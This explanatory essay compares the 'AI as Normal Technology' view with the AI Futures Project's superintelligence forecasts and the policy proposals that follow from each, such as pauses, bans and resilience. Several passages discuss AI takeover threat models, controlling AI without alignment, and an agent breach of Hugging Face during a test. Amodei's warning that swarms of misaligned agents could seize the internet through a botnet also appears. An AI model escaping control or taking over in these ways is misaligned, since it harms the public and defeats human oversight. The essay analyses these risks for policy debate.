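Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the objections point by point because they thought the two sides would talk past each other, but the guide includes replies to some of them. The dispute over how fast AI spreads comes last of the six because it needs the most evidence.

Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to people learning more from each experience, and thinks future AI could match or exceed them. A reader replied that learners may be reusing balance and steering abilities that evolution has already given them, so they start with more data than it seems. The AI Futures Project is right that nothing obvious limits AI to human learning efficiency, but we can't infer from this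 how soon AI will reach that level. Faster learning also wouldn't shorten a drug trial in which researchers have to wait five years to see whether patients survive.

The rebuttal mocks the claim that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses similar arguments to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. It may be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The rebuttal also questions whether human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters available, but superforecasters later surpassed them, and teams of superforecasters then did better still.

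Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit. Better polls, training and tools can improve forecasts, and people can use AI to improve their own. This is a good answer as long as people add something to the AI's forecasts. If forecasting becomes like chess, people using AI will do no better than the AI alone, and we will learn little from the comparison about who is in control.

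**Control without alignment.** The AI Futures Project supports the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but mainly to buy time while AI is still close to human ability. A strong password protects an ordinary person from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the project thinks a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad. Narayanan and Kapoor restate in the guide that control without alignment doesn't even seem especially hard. Their position is reasonable if no AI will ever greatly outperform people working with AI, so this disagreement mostly follows from the one about superintelligence.

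Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI takeover in this category but not nuclear war, which depends on events nobody can know in advance. The AI Futures Project replies that the two risks are more alike than they seem. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also points to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as speculative because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The guide doesn't address this reply. A risk that research could settle is not necessarily small, and the asteroid was worth tracking while its chance of impact was 2%.

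In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI but decline to predict what comes after it. They compare this with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when planning for factories was useful but nobody could have predicted computers. The AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they expect the next stage in 50 to 100 years. It argues that even a distant danger deserves some early work, since people now regret that earlier generations overused antibiotics and delayed dealing with climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide restates their position without replying to this argument. How much early work is worthwhile depends on whether anyone can identify something useful to do. The antibiotics example only partly supports the case for early work, because doctors knew about resistance almost from the start.

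### How fast is AI spreading?

The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of studying the most cautious users. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient right away, without permission. The group cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 62% of programmers said they already used it. The group thinks AI spreads unusually fast because it is general enough, and in some ways humanlike enough, for people to use it much as a lawyer uses a paralegal.

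Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion also depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included turning dictation into notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

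Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI seems to spread faster than it does. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and many had tried it at work by then. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually don't.

"AI as Normal Technology" originally cited figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study that produced those figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Newer data are mixed.

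| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, according to OpenAI | 200 million in August 2024 | 800 million in October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| American firms using AI, on a US Census Bureau question | 18% | 22% eight months later, in 2026 | Mostly Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 | AI Futures Project |
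| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The ChatGPT figures weaken one of the guide's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that growth had slowed sharply once the curious early users had signed up, and that ChatGPT had taken about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. The number of users then quadrupled in 14 months, until about a tenth of the world's population was using it every week. That is very fast growth for a product less than three years old. But the figures don't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT, and some weekly users may ask only one question a week.

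Census Bureau figures cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) show much slower growth. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half in a little under five years. Growth may speed up, as it often does midway through a technology's spread. However, a firm can count as a user without having reorganised anything, so the deeper changes that mattered for electricity would take longer.

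McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the source of the last two rows, offers the closest parallel to the early electric factories. Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but the share of firms that see any effect on profit hasn't changed. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if firms are adopting agents without reorganizing their work, much as early factories installed electric motors but kept their old buildings. There are other possible explanations. For example, competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, or the newest agents may not have had time to affect a year's accounts.

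The AI Futures Project prefers to measure how much people will pay for AI, and on that measure its case is strong, because the leading AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than in *AI 2027*. AI is reaching people faster than earlier technologies did, but there is little sign yet that it is transforming most businesses any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about this transformation, so it has held up fairly well.

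### Research inside the laboratory

None of those figures tests the AI Futures Project's most important argument, which is that AI companies could set off an intelligence explosion just by using their own models for research, even if hospitals, law firms and factories adopted nothing. The companies can do this as soon as a model works, they know best how to use it, and few rules restrict them. The group thinks a resulting superintelligence could then help remove barriers to adoption elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It considers governments and armed forces the most important other adopters. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the group's scenario.

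Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that recursive self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. An AI can't learn what is in a company's private records, or how patients will respond to a new drug, by rewriting its own code. They also thought in September 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

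METR's report on Anthropic found that the company adopted AI quickly, which supports the AI Futures Project on that point. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would take a gradually larger role in AI research, and METR's finding that it mostly assists people is compatible with that. But gradual change can still be fast, and the AI Futures Project points out that its own forecasts also contain no sudden jumps, only curves that become very steep.

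Some evidence also suggests that AI can't yet replace the researchers. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In a paper with nearly the same title, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and they test whether AI can do research alone. AI could make human researchers much faster without being able to do that.

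Narayanan (2026) has since stated the exception more prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously but that he wasn't very worried about it, because nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, which could begin in a laboratory without affecting employment.

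OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the clearest challenge to the guide's claim that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The breach happened during a test, before any customer was using the agents for the kind of work being tested. If an internal test counts as deployment, then deployment can happen in an afternoon, without the delays that slow adoption in a hospital or a factory. But the breach supports another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since stricter isolation and fewer privileges would probably have stopped it.

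Kapoor and Narayanan responded at length in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They observe that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the year's breaches as a crisis for alignment, and they present their own view as a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. Narayanan was still defending the wider argument in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in an interview whose title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up his objection to superintelligence.

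Both men have said they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. If AI can gain power only through adoption, which is slow, people will have years to respond to even very rapid improvement in the laboratory. But slow adoption elsewhere will offer little protection if AI can gain power directly from the laboratory.

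## Why do the two beliefs lead to opposed policies?

The two sides recommend opposite policies because they fear different dangers. If the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, the world is safest when very few people can build one. But if people using AI against each other is the bigger threat, it is safest for as many people as possible to have good defences, often including powerful AI of their own. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can resolve the disagreement by compromise.

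Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one example of the conflict. They let a small hospital look for security flaws in its own software, and they reduce a few large companies' control over AI. But nobody can recall a model after its release, and one that turned out to be uncontrollable would already be on thousands of computers.

### From normal technology to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose resilience, which spreads defences across society, over nonproliferation, which limits who can build or hold powerful AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

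1. Most harm will come from people using AI for their own ends, including terrorists, hostile states and companies that widen inequality.
2. Too many people can build capable AI for governments to keep it from them for long.
3. A policy that depends on keeping AI in a few hands fails badly if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.
4. Those few hands would also hold a dangerous amount of power.
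5. Governments should therefore protect the things that attackers target.

They explain why the defences belong with the target using the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving away passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is helping a marketer or a thief, so its maker can't block thieves without also blocking honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

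The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Many organisations have published their methods, and training costs keep falling, but a developer that knows how to train a leading model still needs enough chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Restrictions might therefore extend the American lead by some months. That would matter a great deal to someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but little to someone planning for the next twenty years.

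Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Relying on a few AI models creates a similar danger, because a flaw in a model that supports thousands of products could expose all of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the access needed for some safety research.

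They divide resilience measures into four kinds.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government |
| Defences that help in any future | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers |
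| Measures that could backfire if superintelligence arrives | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope both sides can support the first three. They recommend the last one "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build AI would do this, whereas paying for better defences against it would not. But someone who thinks an AI company might kill everyone can make the same argument against the company, which would be acting on its own controversial belief and making everyone else bear the risk.

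### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Someone can accept much of the normal-technology view and still want strong restrictions. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But he worries about hacking, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even an AI's developers, and he thinks these justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

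In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion may protect jobs for a while without protecting anyone from a terrorist. Their case for resilience against misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on what governments do to help defenders.

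They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, if it burdens the makers of a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. On this scale, voluntary tests before a model's release are fairly mild, and controls on chip exports are modest. A licensing system that decided which models anyone could publish would be much more extreme.

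Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object that mild restrictions won't work for long, so governments will keep adopting harsher ones. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is very hard to obtain. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Holding back dangerous abilities would then mean restricting open models and even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of extraordinary action to say how far they would go.

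Kapoor and Narayanan give US export controls on encryption software as an example of a restriction that went wrong. The government even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. By contrast, automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years. They became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was unsafe, as 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think AI puts under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

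Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why governments neglect resilience partly supports Thompson's case. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together, which they say the United States does badly, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. If Washington can't organise resilience, the realistic choice may be between a flawed restriction and doing very little. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that ordinary policymaking is worth repairing because later technologies will need it too. They also warn that a country relying on restrictions alone will suffer more when those restrictions fail. This gives even someone who agrees with Thompson a good reason to invest in resilience.

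### From near superintelligence to a pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts from the belief that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. It says the companies have no adequate plan for controlling such an AI, and that the leading company will probably be only slightly ahead and unwilling to give up its lead for safety. If people lose control, they may never get it back, so *AI 2040* concludes that governments must slow everyone down before that happens.

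The case for a temporary delay depends on each of these steps. If superintelligence were forty years away, researchers would already have time. If they had nearly solved alignment, a delay would mostly postpone AI's benefits. And if people could recover from losing control of AI, they could learn from their mistakes, as they do with most technologies. The case also assumes that more time would help. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time.

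Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI partly because they worry about concentrated power, but the AI Futures Project wants to slow AI down partly because of the same worry. The Project worries that even if superintelligent AIs obeyed their makers, a handful of people would control all of them for some months. Plan A therefore has governments publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Unlike ordinary nonproliferation, the plan limits how fast AI improves more than how many people can build it.

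In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, when superintelligence is only a year away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that American officials want an agreement because they believe China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone. Open research helps each government check what the other is doing.

A long delay also creates a new danger, because unused computing power would pile up and could drive an even faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to deter each side from breaking the deal by putting its computing power at risk. Life would still change very quickly during the delay. The episode's written introduction says that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

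AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also sets out four ways for the United States to start alone, with tentative figures.

| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | For example, companies must use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare data in advance, and efficiency would keep improving |
| Quotas for computing power | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | It gains most of its extra time early on, when time is less valuable |
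| Older AI only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Outside assessors keep each company below a set level of existential risk | Companies may pressure the assessors, and a government could use the rules to punish a company it dislikes |

The group prefers the risk cap if governments can run it well. In its example, racing ahead would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Each of three leading companies could then run an average risk of about 1% a month. If the three risks were independent, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group admits that this is "enormously high" compared with the limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion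 per flight-hour.

By one estimate, China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) calculate that limiting research on new abilities to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

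### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Their argument depends less than Kokotajlo's on when it arrives, because a later arrival would give the world more time to agree on a ban without making the ban less necessary.

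A ban must cover every country to work, since one exception could be fatal. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Kapoor and Narayanan fear something close to this when they predict that restrictions will become harsher, though Yudkowsky would say the alternative is extinction.

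Supporters of a ban accept that it would have serious drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Yudkowsky said that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

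### The same date, but different policies

People who expect superintelligence soon can still oppose slowing down. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. He concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China, protect its secrets much better and eventually bring AI development into a government project. He thought alignment was difficult but solvable with AI's help, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States room to be careful. He feared a Chinese victory more than an accident, so his short timeline led him to recommend a race.

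*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence. It argues that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from rushing. This works only if rivals can see how far each project has got and stop it in time. A sudden speed-up inside a secret laboratory could defeat it, and a false alarm could start a war. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of MAIM, so the same threat can also support a negotiated slowdown.

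On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published a second essay about pacing AI. Lifland (2026) quotes him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree less about when powerful AI will arrive than about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead.

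Someone can also reject the normal-technology view and still oppose slowing down. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of it and not hold back its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

### Noah Smith's objection

The economist Noah Smith doubts that policymakers should spend so much time on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. After METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that the question is important but may not help anyone decide what to do.

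His first reason is that slowing down would delay the explosion by only a few years. If AI progress were half as fast, an explosion due in 2028 might come in 2030, and one due in 2032 might come in 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe that governments could arrange one, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. He also doesn't expect alignment researchers to keep up with an explosion, because the superintelligent AI would do the decisive research and choose its own goals.

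He also argues that steady progress is already dramatic. Within about three years, AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, yet nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At the same steady pace, AI will be better than people in most fields within fairly few years. Its economic effects could still be sudden, because a technology often spreads quickly through an industry once it becomes good enough to be worth buying.

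Lifland would agree with part of this, since he also thinks a delay of a year or two is not enough. But he believes an agreement between governments could last much longer. Smith's point about alignment is strongest if researchers have to do that work during the explosion. Plan A is meant to let them do it beforehand, while AI is still too weak to take over. Smith's argument about steady progress is harder to answer, because it means governments need a plan for superhuman AI even if the sceptics are right about explosions.

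### How likely must superintelligence be to justify drastic action?

A simple calculation shows how people with the same forecast can disagree about policy. Suppose a government is considering a halt to advanced AI development for the next three years. If AI turns out to be normal during that time, the halt costs *C* in lost benefits and abused power. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive, the expected loss is *L*, and the halt prevents a share *e* of it. The halt is worthwhile on average when the probability of superintelligence is greater than

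*C* / (*C* + *eL*)

If *L* is 200 and *e* is 0.25, the halt prevents a loss of 50. The threshold is then 10/60, or about 17%, if the halt has a cost of 10, and 50% if it has a cost of 50. Ben, the invented forecaster from the first section, gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within three years, so he would support the halt at the lower cost and oppose it at the higher one. Anna, who gave it 5%, would oppose both.

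How well the halt works matters just as much. The last column below uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which slowing down cuts the chance of a takeover from 75% to 40%, preventing about 47% of the loss.

| Cost if AI is normal | Halt prevents 5% of the loss | Halt prevents 25% | Halt prevents 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 50 | 83% | 50% | 35% |

The two sides disagree about all of these numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the loss would be everyone's life. If *L* were 10,000 instead of 200, the threshold would be only 2% even at the higher cost. Smith thinks a slowdown would prevent very little, which would push the threshold towards 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect high costs and think nonproliferation might make catastrophes more likely. If it does, *e* is negative and no probability of superintelligence would justify the policy.

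A policy's effectiveness can also depend on what it leads to. Suppose a one-year pause does nothing by itself but has a 20% chance of leading to a treaty that prevents half the loss. Then *e* is 0.1, and with a cost of 10 the threshold is 33%. Someone who thinks such a treaty is impossible should not support that pause, however soon they expect superintelligence.

Another approach is to look for policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A measure that costs 1 and prevents 25% of a loss of 200 is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 2%.

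Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation altogether. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds, but nobody has comparable data or a precise model for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that if extinction is treated as an infinite loss, even the tiniest chance of it would justify almost anything, which is absurd. These are good reasons not to trust a single figure, but a government that decides to do nothing is also implicitly judging the risk.

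The formula also allows only two futures and one decision, whereas a government could start with a mild measure and tighten it if the evidence got worse. It ignores the harm that a halt could do even if superintelligence were near, such as a war over enforcement. It also doesn't show who would pay or how China would respond. Resilience would change the result too. If better defences cut *L* from 200 to 120, the first threshold would rise from 17% to 25%, making a halt harder to justify.

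### Do beliefs about dates determine policy views?

If most people based their policy views on when they expect superintelligence, giving them an earlier date should change those views. A survey could test this by telling randomly chosen groups different dates and then asking each group about a pause or a ban. Asking people for their own dates and policy views would show less, because researchers couldn't tell from the answers which belief came first.

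Specialists' views about AI seem to come in groups. Narayanan and Kapoor describe entrenched camps with different worldviews, and doubt that evidence will resolve their differences. If they are right, a new forecast alone will move few people from one camp to the other.

Dates can still matter within a camp. When the AI Futures Project published its proposals for domestic pacing, its members disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, which it attributed partly to their different dates for the automated coder. After Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. Their goals had hardly changed, so the new date probably explains much of the shift. But they already believed that superintelligence would be dangerous, and someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears could just as easily respond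 to the same news by wanting to race harder.

Policy preferences can also shape beliefs about timelines. Someone who dislikes government control has a reason to look for flaws in arguments for short timelines, while someone who already wants strict regulation may accept those arguments too easily. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that assumptions, predictions and possibly values reinforce one another within each worldview. They also recall that people sceptical of catastrophic AI risk came together in 2024, largely while fighting California's AI safety bill. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these sceptics objected mainly to what they saw as government overreach.

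## How have timelines been used in political disputes, and who gains from them?

Since 2023, campaigners, executives and politicians have used claims that superintelligence is or isn't near to argue for pauses, bans, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. People on every side of these disputes gain something if the public believes them. These incentives are a good reason to distrust claims that nobody can check, but they don't show whether a forecast is right.

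### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They named no year for superintelligence, but they thought the danger was close enough to justify an immediate pause.

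No leading company paused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for criticising large language models replied that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Musk had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI because he had set up a rival company, xAI, that same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

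That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no timeline and proposed no particular measure, so signing it committed them to little. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had gone further and asked US senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

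### Washington in 2025

Two years later Altman thought superintelligence was close but wanted much less regulation. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Transformer's *Can Alexandr Wang save Meta?* quotes him as writing in June that "the takeoff has started". Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

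On 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. According to Sacks, the prediction had been that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores. He presented this as good news for the administration's approach, which relied on competition and light regulation.

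Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, and *AI 2027* had overestimated the leader's advantage. But it had put the takeoff in 2027, so August 2025 was too early to conclude that the takeoff had failed to arrive.

In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was a venture capitalist, and the New York Times later reported that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest.

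The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal that month. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. They took their date from the industry, where many leading companies aimed to build superintelligence in the coming decade. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. These three have no obvious commercial interest in common. But few of the signatories had any expertise in forecasting AI, so their number is not evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

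### September 2026: pacing or full speed

Amodei's essay of 12 September used a much shorter timeline. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and eventually an international agreement. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

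His deadline falls between March and September 2027, which is unusually precise for a public warning. The prediction will still be hard to judge right or wrong, because he said only that such a swarm *could* exist by then.

Trump responded two days later by phoning Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the fears a hoax. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he also said slowing down would help China, and that Huang promised not to let that happen. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

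Huang had been arguing against such warnings for months. In July he told Axios (2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence AI policy. According to a Chinese report, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), he used the Los Angeles conference to list forecasts that he said had failed, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months.

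The example of radiologists is fair. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level jobs, the best known on that subject, allowed one to five years, so its deadline hasn't passed. Even a list of real failures would show only that some forecasters were overconfident.

It certainly couldn't justify Huang's next claim, made to CBS News, that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. He also said that America should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", and that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang had recently been milder, saying companies should pause or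 pace their work if they felt it was out of control. At a Salesforce event the day after Trump's call, Huang argued that safety was an engineering problem and that no new laws were needed, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *“AI 속도 조절” vs “기술로 해결”⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a Cabinet-level agency. Hinton later warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Someone could accept that deadline for legislation and still expect superintelligence well after 2027, because laws take time to work.

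### November 2026: "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he thought AI already had the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lacked only specialised know-how, "plumbing and experimentation".

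Wang was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reports that Wang took this to show that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts. But nobody had yet verified Alpöge's proof, and even a correct one would show extraordinary ability only in mathematics, which isn't enough for superintelligence. Wang's remaining obstacles are also substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change largely on how long it takes to gain know-how and run experiments.

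Musk went further and wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Huang had used the word just as loosely in September, although he was trying to calm people down. He said a self-driving car was already superintelligent within its narrow field.

Wang wanted the industry to depart from its "default path" but didn't ask for a law. Representative Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress couldn't wait until 2027 and should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to do both and to stop the construction of data centres. Executives who issue warnings evidently can't control how politicians use them, since Ansari's pause would apply to Wang's own company.

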